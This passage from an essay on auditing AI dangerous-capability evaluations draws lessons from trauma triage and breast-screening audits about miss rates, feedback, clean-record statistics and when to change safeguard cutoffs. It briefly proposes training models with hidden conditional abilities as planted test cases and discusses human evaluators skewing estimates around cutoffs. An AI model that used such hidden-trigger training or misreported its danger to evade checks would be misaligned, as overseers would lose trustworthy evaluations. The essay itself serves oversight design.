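An AI company that promises to miss no more than 5% must therefore say whether it means 5% of the dangerous models or 5% of the models it clears. In the earlier example with 100 models, the biased evaluator missed 65% of the dangerous models, but only 12% of the models she cleared were dangerous. The 12% is the figure to compare with t, the probability of danger above which safeguards are worth having.

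### What hospitals achieve

Most trauma systems are far from the under-triage goal, but they stay within the limit for over-triage, the less serious error. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients*, cite a review that found 14% to 34% under-triage and 12% to 31% over-triage.

One reason is that staff don't always follow the criteria. In *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway*, 63% of the missed patients met at least one criterion for calling the trauma team. A Swiss hospital described in *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* could have cut its under-triage from 20% to 4.6% by applying its criteria correctly, but its over-triage would have risen from 76% to about 87%.

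Capacity is another obstacle. *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) estimates that the top American trauma centres would have to grow by 51.5% to treat all the patients they now miss. An AI company with a strict limit on missed threshold crossings would likewise need enough staff and secure computers to guard every model its rule flags.

Newgard and colleagues revised the American guideline for ambulance crews in 2021, partly to reduce under-triage. They consulted 3,958 ambulance staff and replaced a four-step procedure with two lists of criteria, for high and moderate risk. Crews now check whether a patient can follow commands instead of adding up a coma score. The height of fall that meets a criterion for adults is now more than 10 feet, down from 20. A pulse rate higher than the systolic blood pressure is also a new warning sign. Used alone, the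 pulse sign catches only 37% of severely injured patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, but the full list catches more than any one sign.

A better guideline may help only for a while. When Ontario introduced new criteria in 2015, under-triage immediately fell by 15% of its previous level but then rose by 2.4% a year. At that pace, the improvement would be gone in about seven years. Tillmann and colleagues suspect that crews went back to trusting their own impressions as their training faded, though they had no ambulance records to confirm this. They recommend regular feedback to maintain the improvement.

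### Probability categories and audits in breast screening

Radiologists classify mammogram findings with the BI-RADS system, in which some categories stand for a range of cancer probabilities. "Probably benign" means a 2% or lower chance of cancer. Patients in this category usually get another scan after six months instead of a biopsy, and *How to improve your breast cancer program* recommends continuing the scans for two to three years. The next category, 4A, means a chance above 2% and up to 10%, and usually leads to a biopsy.

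Researchers can check these probabilities against patients' outcomes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that doctors found cancer within two years in 0.39% of "probably benign" cases in large datasets, and in about 8.8% of 4A cases at one hospital. A study cited by *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* found a two-year cancer rate of 1.86% for "probably benign" cases among women called back after screening. All three results are within the stated ranges, but averages can hide differences between radiologists. *BI-RADS 3* reports that radiologists often disagree about which findings are probably benign.

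AI evaluators could use similar categories, with a boundary at t, which would avoid the problem with the "under 50%" answer in Anthropic's February survey. BI-RADS also lets a radiologist recommend a biopsy without changing the probability category. An evaluator with the same freedom could ask for safeguards without exaggerating the danger.

Dutch auditors review groups of screening radiologists about every three years. They look at how many women each group calls back for more tests, how many cancers it finds, and what share of the women called back have cancer. *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance and provide recommendations* (Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 groups over ten years. In 2014, one group called back 12.4% of women at their first screening and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, while another called back 3.6% and found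 8.6 per 1,000. The first group probably needed to get better at telling cancers from harmless findings, because it called back more women without finding more cancers.

The auditors made 37 recommendations, all about how many women to call back. Geertse and colleagues could assess the results of 24. The call-back rate moved as advised in 17 cases and met the target after a year in 11 of those. Without a control group, they can't tell whether the audits caused the changes, because unusually high or low rates would tend to move back towards the average anyway.

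Of the 24 recommendations, 19 were to call back fewer women. The auditors had incomplete data on cancers that appeared between screenings, so they could count false alarms more reliably than misses. An AI company could easily have the same imbalance, because customers complain when filters block legitimate work, while nobody may notice a missed crossing. If auditors tell evaluators only about false alarms, the evaluators will probably become more willing to clear models.

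Every three months, Australia's screening programme gives each radiologist a report of the cancers they found and missed, according to *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*.

### Whether feedback improves calibration

Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review of 292 randomised trials, found that feedback usually helps a little. Health professionals who received it followed the recommended practice 6.2 percentage points more often on average, though the median improvement was 2.7 points. Feedback worked better when it covered a person's own work instead of the team's, compared them with top performers and included a plan for improvement. But the trials mostly measured behaviour such as prescribing and ordering tests, so they don't show whether feedback makes people's probability estimates more accurate.

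In 1980, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested whether feedback improves calibration. In each session, volunteers gave probabilities for 200 answers and then saw how well calibrated they had been. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. AI evaluators might therefore learn a lot from one thorough round of feedback, but only if the practice questions closely resemble their judgments about real models.

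### Substitutes for outcomes in AI

A company can check its evaluators' past decisions without waiting for a catastrophe. It could keep every model it clears and test it again a year later with stronger elicitation, which would have caught the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score. The auditors should use only tools that existed while the clearance was in force, because the evaluators made no claim about later ones. If a retested model is over the threshold, the evaluators missed a crossing. This method will undercount misses, because the auditors may also fail to bring out a model's full ability.

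Misuse after release can also reveal a miss. This could work for cyberattacks, which are common, but hardly at all for biological attacks, which are rare. Misuse reports are little help in finding false alarms, because when safeguards work, no one sees what the model would have done without them. To find out, auditors have to test the model in a secure setting with its safeguards off.

Outside evaluators can judge the same model again, as METR did with Anthropic's July models. They should reach their verdict before they see the company's. Dutch breast cancer screening works this way. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a third sometimes settles disagreements.

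The company could also plant test cases. For example, it could train a model to have a harmless ability that appears only under certain conditions, then ask evaluators who don't know this to find out what the model can do. This tests the whole process, from elicitation to the final verdict, whereas seed questions test one estimate at a time.

Radiologists' results on practice mammograms with known answers suggest that the setting affects error rates. In *Radiologist Self-training*, one group of radiologists wrongly flagged about 27% of healthy cases at workshops and 21% at their own clinics. Different people may have chosen each setting, which could explain the difference, but it would still be safer to hide planted models among evaluators' ordinary work.

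Test sets also tend to contain too many dangerous cases. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) used a set in which 10% of cases were abnormal, while Dutch radiologists find cancer in fewer than 1% of the women they screen. Evaluators who expect many planted models may look harder than usual.

### How little a clean record shows

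Suppose auditors recheck ten decisions to clear a model and find no missed crossings. If a share m of all clearances is wrong, and the decisions are independent, the chance of finding none wrong is

(1 − m)<sup>10</sup>.

The chance of a clean record is 5% when about 26% of the company's clearances are wrong, so at 95% confidence the record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. By the same calculation, evaluators who correctly flag ten planted dangerous models could still be missing up to about 26% of such models.

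| Audited decisions, with no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate if the audit detects every miss | If it detects only half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 29 | 10% | 20% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

To show that fewer than 5% of its clearances are wrong, a company would need to audit 59 of them and find no errors. Few companies will release that many frontier models before their tests and staff change. Successive models also resemble each other, so evaluators who are wrong about one are likely to be wrong about the next, and ten decisions may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones. Companies could get larger samples by pooling their audits or by planting many test cases.

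A small audit is better at detecting a bad process than at confirming a good one. If 26% of clearances are wrong, an audit of ten has a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. If only 5% are wrong, the chance is still 40%. A company that lowers its cutoff after the first miss will sometimes do so unnecessarily, but that policy is reasonable when a missed crossing is much worse than a false alarm.

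### When evaluators adapt to the rule

Evaluators can cancel a safety margin just as they can cancel a correction to their figures. In the earlier example, the company lowered its cutoff from 10% to 3.6% because the evaluator's odds were three times too low. Suppose she believes that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and she knows that the company's real level of concern is 10%. She may think the margin is excessive and report 3% to avoid what she sees as a pointless delay. The company then releases the model, although the true chance is 13.6% and a report of 5% would have stopped the release.

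The company can make it harder for evaluators to adjust their estimates to fit the cutoff by collecting the estimates before evaluators learn it, and by having someone else choose it. It can also check whether results cluster just on the passing side of the cutoff. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors paid by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. A company has too few models to see such a pattern in its final verdicts, but it might find one in hundreds of individual test results.

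The bias can also shrink or reverse, especially if audits show evaluators that they underestimate danger. If an evaluator becomes accurate and the cutoff stays at 3.6%, the company is acting as if a missed crossing were 27 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of nine times. If she overcorrects and reports twice the true odds, the company will guard any model with a true chance of danger above 1.8%. The company therefore needs to remeasure the bias after each round of feedback.

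### Changing the rule on a schedule

A company must be able to raise a cutoff that has become too strict, but it will be most tempted to do so when a promising model is waiting for release. It can reduce this temptation by deciding, before it sees the model's results, when it will review the cutoff and what evidence it will require to raise it.

Newgard and colleagues made it easier to add a warning sign to the ambulance guideline than to remove one. They would consider adding a sign if it was at least twice as common in severely injured patients as in others, or if it passed a similar statistical test. They would remove one only if it had no supporting evidence or if several studies had found it almost useless, meaning at most 1.5 times as common in severely injured patients as in others. An AI company could similarly add a criterion on moderate evidence but require repeated evidence to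 drop one.

They also stopped judging signs by the share of flagged patients who were severely injured, because that share depends on how common severe injuries are. AI companies should expect the same problem, because as more models cross a threshold, a larger share of flagged models will be dangerous even if the criterion is no better at telling dangerous models from safe ones.

In 2016, after digital mammography had led radiologists to call back more women, the Dutch programme raised its callback limit for first screenings from 3.5% to 5%, on the advice of the centre that runs the audits. It also raised the minimum number of cancers that groups had to find, from 5.5 to 7 per 1,000 women. Most groups still missed at least one of the targets for first screenings that year, so the programme had not simply set the targets to match existing performance. An AI company that wants to allow fewer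 false alarms could similarly have to show that its evaluators now catch more planted dangerous models.

A clean record doesn't justify removing a safety margin, because the margin may be what kept the record clean. The company should find out how many of the models it guarded only because of the margin were over the threshold. With t at 10%, the margin is unnecessary if fewer than 10% of those models were over the threshold. Showing this at 95% confidence would take 29 such models, none of them over the threshold, so most companies would have to keep the margin until they could measure the bias another way, such as with planted cases.

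Lowering the cutoff can require much less evidence than raising it. The company could lower it after one confirmed miss or a late audit. An outside body should approve any increase, and the increase, like a looser threshold, should not apply to models already in training.
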